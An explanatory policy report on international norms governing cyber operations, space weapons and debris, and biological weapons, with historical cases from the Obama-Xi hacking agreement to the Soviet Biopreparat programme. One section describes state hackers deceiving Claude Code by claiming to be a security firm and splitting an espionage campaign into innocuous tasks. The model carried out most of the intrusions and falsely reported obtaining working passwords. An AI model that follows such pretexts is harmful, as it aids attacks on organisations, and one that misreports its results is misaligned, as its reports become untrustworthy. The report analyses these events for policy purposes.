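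It isn't clear that Volt Typhoon broke the infrastructure norm, because the norm concerns damage and the group has only gained access. But a state with access to a water company's control system has most of what it needs to damage the system later, and the norm may not clearly apply until the water supply has already been cut off.

Governments have done little better with the norm on territory. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece from March 2026, argues that nobody has ever applied it. Its main example is the online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which local authorities have tolerated or protected and which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The UN lists the norm as voluntary, and governments disagree about whether international law imposes such a duty, but the piece treats it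 as legally binding.

Russia briefly cooperated with the United States against cybercriminals. In May 2021 criminals whom US officials believed to be in Russia attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the US East Coast. President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against such gangs, and in January 2022 Russia's security service detained 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, at America's request. The cooperation ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

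### The Obama-Xi understanding

The promise about trade secrets followed more than a year of American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. Attorney General Eric Holder called these the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. On 16 September, nine days before he and Xi announced their agreement, he called China's alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" and said he was ready to take countermeasures. SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* reports that the threat had apparently rattled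 Beijing.

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records a promise by the United States and China that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and similar company data, if the aim was to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise covers only theft with a commercial motive, so Chinese hackers could still steal the plans of a fighter jet for their air force, and American agencies could still spy on a Chinese company for national security.

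The promise required different concessions from the two sides. Public Papers of the Presidents (2015) records Obama saying that the US government did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, so by his account he conceded nothing. Xi agreed to stop something that China had always denied doing, but he did not have to admit to it. The two governments also agreed to answer requests for help with investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline. In September 2026 they announced a similar channel for AI incidents.

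The best-known evidence of what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye counted network break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. The monthly count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline became noticeable in mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi reached their understanding, so the understanding can't have caused the early part of the fall, although it may have helped to continue it.

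The indictments fit the timing of the decline better, since they came just before it. FireEye also pointed to changes inside China. Xi was tightening his control over the armed forces, and at the end of 2015 he moved many of their hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force. That reorganisation may have interrupted operations and made it harder for officers to steal secrets for companies on the side. If so, Chinese hacking might have fallen for a while even without American pressure.

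Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, and it noted that the remaining operations seemed more focused. Moving work from the military to the civilian Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful, would also have lowered the count. The count is also weak evidence of motive. Stealing a jet engine design could help a Chinese manufacturer, the air force or both, and the understanding forbade only theft intended to help the manufacturer.

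By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was not keeping its promise. The US Trade Representative reported in March that China was still hacking American companies to obtain their secrets, and in November that China had not fundamentally changed its behaviour. These reports supported the case for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office had an interest in the finding. But Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, also said in November that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

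In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security. The men's group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it access to many clients at once. Prosecutors said this campaign began in about 2014. If they were right, some of the theft had continued throughout, rather than stopping and resuming by 2018. That supports the view that Chinese hackers had partly switched to quieter methods.

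The evidence shows at most that American pressure, and the promise it produced, helped to reduce one kind of theft for perhaps two years. No one can show even that much for the UN norm on infrastructure. The promise covered one specific practice, which private security companies could often see on their customers' networks. It came with a threat of sanctions, and China could keep it without giving up any military advantage. The promise later weakened, plausibly because this bargain broke down. Once the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods anyway, Beijing had less to gain from restraint.

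### The dispute over whether cyber norms matter

Laura Brent, in CNAS's *Geopolitics Keeps Overruling Cyber Norms, So What's the Alternative?* (2022), argues that norms will always struggle when they conflict with states' core interests. She still thinks negotiating them is useful because it makes governments talk and learn how others see a problem. Her argument explains the difference between the two agreements fairly well. Russia sees control over Ukraine as a core interest, and China sees Taiwan the same way, whereas stealing a solar company's price list is profitable but not essential to either country's security.

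James Van de Velde, a former arms control official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* that norms arise from what states already do, as they did at sea, where everyone can see how others treat a warship. He considers a promise not to attack infrastructure a pledge rather than a norm, and one that Russia could break in secret. The United States would hold back, because its officials take such commitments seriously. He also expects the United States would often keep quiet about breaches, since an accusation could reveal how its agencies had found the malware.

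Van de Velde adds that spying tools and weapons are hard to tell apart in cyberspace, because they differ mainly in what the intruder intends to do. American diplomats might therefore oppose their own country's espionage. He also considers the norm redundant in peacetime, when damaging another country's infrastructure is already illegal, and useless in war, when states would ignore it.

Some of this has held up well. Volt Typhoon is close to the kind of threat he described, and it is hard to classify because spying is difficult to tell apart from preparation for an attack. But there is little sign that the norm has constrained the United States. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. American agencies also published detailed technical information about Volt Typhoon, despite the risk of showing the hackers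 how they had been caught.

The political scientist Joseph Nye replied to the sceptics that norms take time. States took nearly two decades after the first use of nuclear weapons to reach their first agreements on controlling them, and they began to treat cyberspace as a serious security problem only in the late 1990s. He also argued that a norm is still useful after a state breaks it, because the breach gives other states grounds to respond.

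In *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues (2022) also argue that a norm can influence a government whose leaders reject it, because it changes what other countries and the public at home expect. They want the United States to penalise states that violate emerging norms, and to begin by announcing limits on its own operations. They are not optimistic about a large agreement because, by their account, the major powers still act with considerable impunity. They add that cyber operations are hard to attribute, which makes it hard to punish anyone.

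Mazarr and colleagues nevertheless think that an unwritten norm may be forming. They note that no major cyber power had launched widespread destructive attacks on another, and that all of them had endorsed statements against attacking critical infrastructure. The absence of such attacks is important, but fear of retaliation in kind could also explain it. The research also ended in 2020, before Volt Typhoon became publicly known. Restraint toward an opponent too weak to retaliate would be stronger evidence of a norm, but Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015, when Ukraine could do little to Russia's in return.

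Nye's argument works only if governments cite the norm when they respond, and their record is mixed. When the United States and Britain condemned Chinese hacking in December 2018, both cited China's 2015 promises, so they could accuse it of breaking its word as well as harming their companies. The White House made no such argument after NotPetya. Because the 2017 talks had collapsed over which responses to a cyberattack were lawful, a victim that pointed to a breach still could not count on others to accept its response. Ruhl and colleagues add that states reveal so little about their operations that outsiders often can't tell a norm that governments follow from one they merely endorse.

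### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state, which China denied. The hackers told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless.

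Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. It examined the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few important points, such as deciding whether to move from examining a network to breaking into it. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. Some outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for them to check its account.

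The existing norms apply to a state's use of information technology of any kind, so a government can't escape them by handing the work to an AI model. Espionage is a harder problem because the norms barely cover it. Ruhl and colleagues explain that the UN experts treated spying as outside their mandate. The norm on infrastructure would apply only if the operation had damaged or impaired a public service, but Anthropic reported theft of information. The 2015 promise might cover secrets taken from the technology and chemical companies, but only if the hackers meant to help Chinese businesses, which Anthropic did not establish.

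The norm on territory is also hard to apply here. It applies to internationally wrongful acts, and states dispute whether ordinary espionage is one. If it did apply, the US government would have had to act once it knew what the hackers were doing through an American company's service, but Anthropic had already closed their accounts. Another of the eleven norms encourages states to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and the United Nations guidance of 2021 suggests requiring suppliers to build safety into their products. A government could cite that guidance when asking AI developers to watch for hacking, but a general-purpose coding assistant isn't in itself a malicious tool.

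EU Cyber Direct warns that norms written for conduct directed by people are hard to apply to autonomous systems. The norms use the words "intentionally" and "knowingly", so if an intelligence service told an AI agent to copy files from a water company and the agent shut down a pumping station by mistake, the service could say that it neither intended the damage nor knew it would happen. Governments could close this gap without a new treaty by agreeing to interpret the norms as making a state responsible for whatever its AI agents do in an operation it started.

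AI made attribution easier in the Anthropic case. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and publicly blamed a Chinese state group two months later, much sooner than governments attributed NotPetya. It could do so because the hackers used a closed model on Anthropic's servers, where the company could study their instructions and account details. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no developer would have had those records, and investigators would have had to work from the traces left on the victims' networks.

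## Outer space: the nuclear ban, debris guidelines and the pledge against anti-satellite tests

States have governed space with both binding law and voluntary norms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Space agencies later agreed on voluntary guidelines to limit debris, and since 2022 a group of governments has pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. All three are norms of conduct, because they leave countries free to build rockets, satellites and most weapons. States have followed them most readily when they had to give up little to do so, whether or not the rules were legally binding.

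### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Parties to the Outer Space Treaty promise in Article IV not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They also promise not to build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. More than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

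Project Ploughshares' *Norms, space security, and arms control* explains that states have long accepted the passive military use of satellites as "peaceful", and that the treaty barely addresses more aggressive uses. A state may put a conventional weapon in orbit, fire a missile at a satellite from the ground, or send a nuclear missile through space, because a missile on a ballistic path never enters orbit. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle, and the US government accepted that tests without a nuclear warhead did not break the treaty. China tested a similar system in 2021, according to the Reuters story *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026).

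The article also does not prohibit a state from building a nuclear weapon for use in space and keeping it on the ground. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit.

The superpowers accepted the ban partly because they had little use for what it prohibited. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and over the following months the radiation damaged several satellites, including Britain's Ariel 1. According to the Greek site myportal.gr, Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space policy at Durham University, told Bloomberg that both superpowers largely abandoned nuclear anti-satellite weapons because the effects were widespread and indiscriminate. Long-range missiles were also more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit, and they were ready at any moment,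 whereas a satellite passes over its target only at certain times. By 1963 both governments had said that they would not station nuclear weapons in orbit, so the treaty turned an existing restraint into law.

No state is known to have broken this part of the treaty in nearly sixty years, but for most of that time no state had a strong reason to. Russia may have one now, because Ukrainian forces rely on Starlink, SpaceX's network of thousands of communication satellites. Shooting down so many satellites one at a time would be impractical, but a nuclear explosion could disable much of the network at once.

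In February 2024 the US government announced that Russia was developing a nuclear device for this purpose. American officials linked the programme to Cosmos-2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022, but did not believe it carried a nuclear weapon. Russia said it was testing how instruments withstand radiation. Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, replied that the satellite's unusual orbit had too little radiation for the accelerated tests Russia described, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia May Be Testing Potential Nuclear Capable Anti-Satellite Weapon*.

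The United States and Japan then asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Their draft resolution went further than the treaty by also urging states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. In April 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Kyiv Post wrongly reports that Russia objected to a ban on all weapons in space. Russia and China had tried to widen the draft to cover all weapons, and the Council had rejected their amendment. Russia was still calling for a general ban in August 2026, according to TASS's *Russian envoy cautions US, West against triggering arms race in outer space* (2026). The veto did not change Russia's duties under the treaty, but it added to the suspicion, since a government with no plans for such a weapon would have lost little by voting yes. However, Russia also wanted to ban American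 weapons, which gave it a motive for refusing to treat nuclear weapons separately.

In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Russia was developing a satellite "designed to carry a nuclear weapon". In November German media reported that Russia had for several years kept such a satellite, Sputnik-S, near Moscow, ready for launch. Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December* adds that NATO countries had exchanged warnings of a launch within 60 days. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, had estimated that a nuclear explosion would disable about a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days, and the rest over the following months.

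NATO has not publicly confirmed the reports, and the Kremlin dismissed them. Bowen called the affair nuclear sabre-rattling, because Russia would risk losing its own satellites too. That risk may not restrain Russia. German security sources told the reporters that Western forces depend more on satellites than Russia's do, so an explosion could give Russia a temporary military advantage.

Even if the reports are accurate, Russia has not broken Article IV, because the satellite remains on the ground. Russian leaders also deny the plan instead of defending it, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests they still recognise the norm. But the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that there would be virtually no effective countermeasure once such a satellite was in orbit. Other states could punish Russia for launching it, but they probably could not prevent its use.

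Some people have proposed the treaty as a model for governing AI. Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued that it showed rivals could cooperate even at the height of the Cold War, Quartz reported. She admired its brevity. The negotiators kept to what they could agree on, so a framework was in place before anyone landed on the Moon. But Quartz pointed out that governments later rushed to address what the treaty had left out. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation considered such limitations inevitable in any treaty, and argued that governments would also need to create a body that could adjust the rules for AI.

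He also pointed out that businesses already use AI everywhere, which is a more serious weakness in the comparison. In 1967 the superpowers gave up a weapon that neither had placed in orbit or much wanted. An AI treaty on the same model would be easiest to negotiate for uses that no government or company yet depends on.

### The debris guidelines

Space debris includes dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments. In low orbit it travels at more than seven kilometres per second, so even a small piece can destroy a working satellite. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned in 1978 that collisions could produce fragments that cause further collisions, until spaceflight became too dangerous.

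The leading space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Europe, published voluntary guidelines in 2002 through their joint debris committee. The agencies asked operators to release as little debris as possible, prevent explosions, avoid collisions and clear the most heavily used orbits after a mission. The UN's space committee adopted a shorter version in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. The UN version recommends limiting how long dead objects stay in low orbit but sets no number of years.

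Under the agencies' guidelines, a satellite in low orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission. Traces of atmosphere slow satellites down, and the effect is much stronger at lower altitudes. A satellite at 500 kilometres usually falls within several years on its own, but one at 800 kilometres can stay up for more than a century, so its operator has to save enough fuel to lower the orbit or steer the satellite into the atmosphere.

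The European Space Agency's latest Space Environment Report (ESA, 2026) found that compliance has improved. Among satellites that needed action to meet the 25-year limit, the share that met it each year ranged from 5% to 85% over the last decade, with a clear upward trend. For rocket stages, the range was 45% to 90%. The share of rocket stages that operators steered back into the atmosphere rose from 10% to over 65% in the same decade.

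The overall figures hide large differences between satellites. ESA's charts give the following shares for satellites that ended their missions between 2020 and 2024.

| Mass of satellite | Met the 25-year limit | Met a five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Much of this compliance required no sacrifice, because many large constellations fly in low orbits, where satellites fall quickly anyway. Among satellites of 100 to 1,000 kilograms, a class that constellations dominate, 91% worked in orbits that already met the 25-year limit. Operators moved fewer than 1% from a longer-lived orbit into one that met it, and about 8% remained in orbits that did not. Some companies may have chosen low orbits partly because of the guideline, but low orbits also give faster connections. Still, operators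 took some action to bring down just over half of the satellites in this class even though the guideline did not require it, which suggests that disposal has become normal practice for the largest operators.

Compliance has also been high in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites stay above the same point on the Equator. There is no atmosphere there to bring them down, so the guidelines ask operators to raise dead satellites into a "graveyard" orbit at least 235 kilometres higher. Of the satellites that reached the end of their missions each year over the last decade, operators tried to move 85% to 100% out of geostationary orbit and succeeded with 70% to 90%. This is plausibly because they all share one narrow and valuable ring, where a drifting satellite directly threatens its neighbours.

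ESA still considers compliance far too low. Even if all launches stopped, collisions between existing objects would keep adding debris in low orbit. If current trends continue, ESA expects the long-term risk to reach four times its initial sustainability target. In 2023 it tightened its own standard, which binds only ESA projects. The new version cuts the limit on how long a spacecraft may stay in orbit after its mission from 25 years to five, and requires the total chance of a collision before re-entry to stay below one in a thousand.

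The United States went further by making a five-year limit a condition for private operators. American companies must get a licence from the FCC, the telecommunications regulator, for the radio frequencies their satellites use. The FCC already required debris plans and had used 25 years as its benchmark for removing satellites from low orbit. In September 2022 it adopted a rule that these satellites must come down within five years of finishing their missions. The rule applied to satellites launched from late September 2024, including foreign ones whose operators wanted to serve the American market. An operator that could not show how it would comply could be refused a licence.

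*Payloads Clearance in Low Earth Orbit*, from the satellite equipment company Kratos, questions the value of a stricter limit when many operators miss the old one, and compares it to lowering a speed limit that drivers already ignore. The comparison leaves out the FCC's power to enforce its licences. In 2023 the company Dish agreed to pay $150,000 for leaving a geostationary satellite 122 kilometres above its working orbit instead of the 300 kilometres in its approved plan. The sum was small for Dish, but a voluntary guideline could not have imposed any penalty. The main limit on the American rule is its reach, since a Chinese operator that serves only Chinese customers doesn't need an FCC licence.

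The European Union may do something similar. Its proposed Space Act would require launch companies to submit debris plans when they apply for authorisation, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). Another firm, E+H, reports that a compromise text from March 2026 would add stricter reporting and binding rules about which satellite must give way to avoid a collision. In both cases, years of voluntary guidelines gave lawmakers technical standards they could turn into law.

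### The pledge against destructive tests

The 2002 guidelines discouraged states from blowing up satellites on purpose, but four countries have done so with missiles since 2007. The counts below include only the fragments that radars could track, and each test also produced many smaller ones.

| Test | Target | Altitude | Tracked fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | Weather satellite Fengyun-1C | About 850 km | About 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
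| United States, February 2008 | Spy satellite USA-193 | About 250 km | About 175 | All fell by the end of 2009 |
| India, March 2019 | Test satellite Microsat-R | About 280 km | About 130 | All fell by 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | Dead satellite Cosmos-1408 | About 480 km | About 1,800 | Most have fallen |

The altitude of the tests mattered more than the weapons used. In 2025, eighteen years after China's test, ESA still counted fragments of Fengyun-1C separately among the objects that pass dangerously close to satellites. ESA (2025) reports that re-entries of debris from Russia's lower-altitude test peaked within a year. The United States and India both defended their tests partly by citing the low altitude, which suggests they felt some obligation to limit debris.

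A destructive test is easy to detect and attribute. Infrared satellites pick up the missile's launch, and radars soon find hundreds of objects where there had been one. Analysts can trace the fragments' orbits back to a single time and place, then match these to the launch. The US government publicly blamed Russia on the day of the 2021 test.

A country that destroys a satellite in a test also puts its own spacecraft at risk, because the fragments spread around the Earth and cross many other orbits. After Russia's 2021 test, the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their docked spacecraft.

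In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests. A direct-ascent missile flies straight from the Earth to its target without first going into orbit. The pledge is political and narrow. A state that makes it may still build and keep such missiles, fire them past a satellite in a test, use them in a war, or test weapons that are already in orbit.

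On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Russia and China argued that the pledge would let the United States keep a weapon it had already tested and would not address weapons in orbit.

Far fewer states have made the commitment than voted for it. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* reports that 38 had made it as of August 2026, including all 27 EU members. That is about a fifth of the UN's membership, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites since 2007, only the United States has joined. The other three, China, Russia and India, are the critical states, because the norm can achieve little without them.

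No government is publicly known to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since November 2021. This is weak evidence that the pledge works, because such tests were already rare. Governments carried out four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none. There were also no tests for eleven years between 2008 and 2019, before the pledge existed.

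The lull may have other causes. The states most likely to test have not made the pledge, and they may be holding back to protect their own satellites. They can also learn much of what they need from tests that create no debris, such as firing a missile at an empty point in space. The evidence for the pledge's effect would be stronger if a state had cancelled a planned test because of it, or if one of the three critical states had joined.

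An earlier period of restraint also ended abruptly. Project Ploughshares describes a norm against anti-satellite tests in the 1980s that rested on national moratoriums. The Soviet Union announced one in 1983, and the US Congress blocked further tests against satellites after an American test in 1985. No one destroyed a satellite with a missile for more than twenty years, until China, which had taken no part in those moratoriums, carried out the most damaging test of all.

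Even if every state obeyed a norm against anti-satellite tests, it would remove only part of the debris problem. ESA attributes 2% of the break-ups in the last decade to deliberate acts and 43% to faults in propulsion systems. In 2024, break-ups added more than 3,000 tracked fragments, about as many as China's 2007 anti-satellite test. Most of the 2024 fragments came from propulsion failures.

### Weapons in orbit, close approaches and jamming

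In late October 2026 China tested a kind of weapon that the pledge does not cover. *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* reports that China had launched the weapon into orbit several months earlier and that the weapon could attack another satellite with a missile or other projectile. A Pentagon official confirmed the test. According to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*, it took place about 200 miles up and created no dangerous debris field. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit* notes that it is unclear whether the weapon hit anything.

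China would not have broken the pledge even if it had joined. Its apparent care to avoid debris is consistent with a norm against debris, but the stronger reason may be that Chinese astronauts live on a space station at a similar altitude.

The United States also has weapons in orbit, as Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged publicly for the first time on 14 September 2026. He did not say what they were or when they had been deployed. Project Ploughshares had earlier thought that a norm against weapons in orbit still seemed to be holding. Events in 2026 have made that view out of date, although neither country's conventional weapons break the 1967 treaty.

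Close approaches are harder to govern than missile tests because the same manoeuvre can serve many purposes. A satellite may approach another to inspect it, refuel it, remove it from orbit or attack it. Radar can show how close the two came, but it can't establish the purpose of the approach. China has shown that its spacecraft can latch onto other Chinese satellites and move them to new orbits, which would be useful both for clearing debris and for disabling an enemy's satellite. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached a commercial one belonging to ICEYE US, a radar imaging company. Analysts said this could have been a rehearsal for an attack.

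A ban on all close approaches would also prevent repairs and debris removal. A more practical rule would require operators to announce a manoeuvre and get the other side's consent. Other states could check whether an operator had done so, even though they could not check its intentions.

Jamming is difficult for different reasons. A jammer drowns out a satellite's signal with radio noise, often from the ground. Jamming leaves no debris, and its effects can end when the operator switches the jammer off, so other countries have less to fear from it and less reason to join a response. Norwegian intelligence accused Russia of disrupting GPS signals during a NATO exercise in 2018. International telecommunications rules forbid harmful interference, but they leave states largely free to use military radio equipment as they choose.

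Visner and Sharfman (2021), in *Development of Cybersecurity Norms for Space Systems*, argue that a norm can survive occasional violations but matters little once they are pervasive and go unpunished. They thought that a fragile norm protected space systems from hacking, because nobody had publicly acknowledged such an attack by late summer 2021. The norm lasted only until February 2022, when hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. In May, Western governments blamed Russia for the attack.

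The paper may mistake a lack of known attacks for restraint. But it does give a good reason to state a norm before threatening punishment. A government that backs down can claim to be following a shared rule instead of giving in to a rival, so it loses less face.

### The UN talks in 2026

For decades governments have disagreed about what kind of rules to negotiate. Most Western governments prefer to begin with responsible behaviour, such as giving notice of close approaches. Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in space, which they proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Their draft, which had no verification system, would have banned weapons in orbit but not the development of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. It would therefore have prohibited the weapons that the United States now admits to having but let China and Russia keep the missiles they had tested.

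An earlier UN working group on space threats ended in 2023 without agreeing on a report, according to SIPRI. The General Assembly then created a group that covers both approaches. UNODA says the group meets twice a year from 2025 to 2028 and is supposed to recommend ways to prevent an arms race in space. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) reports that the first session returned to the old disputes. Jessica West and her co-author saw only cautious progress at the second, where delegates avoided discussing some of the most serious threats.

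The discussion became more specific at the third session in July 2026, where several delegations wanted to protect satellites that provide essential civilian or humanitarian services. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested that states could identify these satellites in the UN's existing register of space objects. The foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, also proposed that states not approach other countries' satellites without consent and not deliberately create large amounts of debris. It recommended that states share information about planned activities under Article XI of the 1967 treaty, which lets the UN pass such information to every government.

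The Philippines argued that the treaty's duty of "due regard" for other states already requires reliable and timely notice of flights, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026). These suggestions would build on existing law, so states could adopt many of them before deciding whether to ban space weapons.

That dispute did not ease. In August the EU called for norms of responsible behaviour alongside future binding agreements. The same month Russia criticised Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence network that would include weapons in space, and repeated its call for a ban. In the autumn Carlos Foradori, the Argentine diplomat who chairs the working group, was modest about its achievements, telling Arab News that having every country take part was already "a very positive accomplishment" (*Security and sustainability in space must go hand in hand*, 2026).

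At the fourth session in November, Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba issued a joint statement condemning the United States for placing weapons in orbit. Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, reports that they also rejected voluntary transparency measures as a substitute for binding law and called for a treaty that states could verify. China joined the statement within weeks of its own reported weapon test in orbit.

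## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes much further than the rules for cyberspace or outer space. It is legally binding, and it bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons as well as using them. But no international agency inspects laboratories to check that governments comply. The convention is therefore a precedent for a strong norm with weak verification, and it offers little evidence about voluntary norms.

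### What the convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. Many governments also reserved the right to use them against an enemy who used them first. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and negotiations for a complete ban followed. The convention took effect in March 1975. By the end of 2025 it had 189 parties, and the eight states outside it included Israel, Egypt and Syria.

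Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins if the type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have equipment designed to deliver such agents as weapons. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, because it covers every possible agent and makes legality depend on the purpose. A company may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but an army that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty. A laboratory that grows far more than any vaccine test needs would struggle to justify the amount.

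The criterion has kept the ban up to date, since it already covers viruses that have yet to be designed. It also makes breaches hard to prove, because an inspector who found a tank of anthrax would still have to establish what it was for. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, which is why some experts increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible.

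Article I mentions neither use nor research. The parties agreed in 1996 that the ban covers use, since nobody can use a weapon without first having it. Whether it covers research is less clear, because a government may study a dangerous pathogen to defend against it.

The convention bans the development of biological weapons but does not restrict the underlying technology, so any country may build laboratories and train biologists. An equivalent treaty for AI would forbid states from building systems intended for mass killing but, unlike chip controls, would not limit who could train a general-purpose model.

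A state that suspects another of cheating can call a meeting of the parties or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. No government used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia alleged that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The other three permanent members, the United States, Britain and France, voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. Any permanent member could veto an investigation of itself.

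The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons, but not reports that someone is making them. Even this limited power is disputed. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of the procedure in October 2026.

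### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and signed it in 1972. The next year it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed medicines and vaccines. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled enormous quantities of pathogens, including anthrax and smallpox. Its staff prepared some of these pathogens for delivery by intercontinental missile. The medical cover was convincing because a real vaccine institute would have needed much of the same equipment.

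Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement that the American programme was over. The United States had ended it, but without inspections it had no good way to convince them.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The explanation was plausible because people can catch anthrax from infected meat and the disease occurred naturally among livestock in the region. The US government publicly questioned it in 1980, but some American scientists found it credible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988.

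Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier considered the meat story plausible, then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind from the military compound, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team could do this work only because the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

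Defectors revealed the rest of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting for the long delay in exposing the programme. Western governments had also been slow to act on their suspicions. Even after Pasechnik's account, the United States and Britain confronted Moscow privately and made no complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

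Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with American and British experts. The visitors saw several civilian institutes, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and outsiders still can't establish whether it is true.

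Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it began making biological weapons in the 1980s, so it was not yet a full party. By the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison from mould. The ceasefire required Iraq to admit UN inspectors, who had far greater powers than any arms control treaty provides.

For four years, Iraq continued to deny having had a biological weapons programme. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories cultivate bacteria. That was far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, it also admitted that it had loaded them into weapons.

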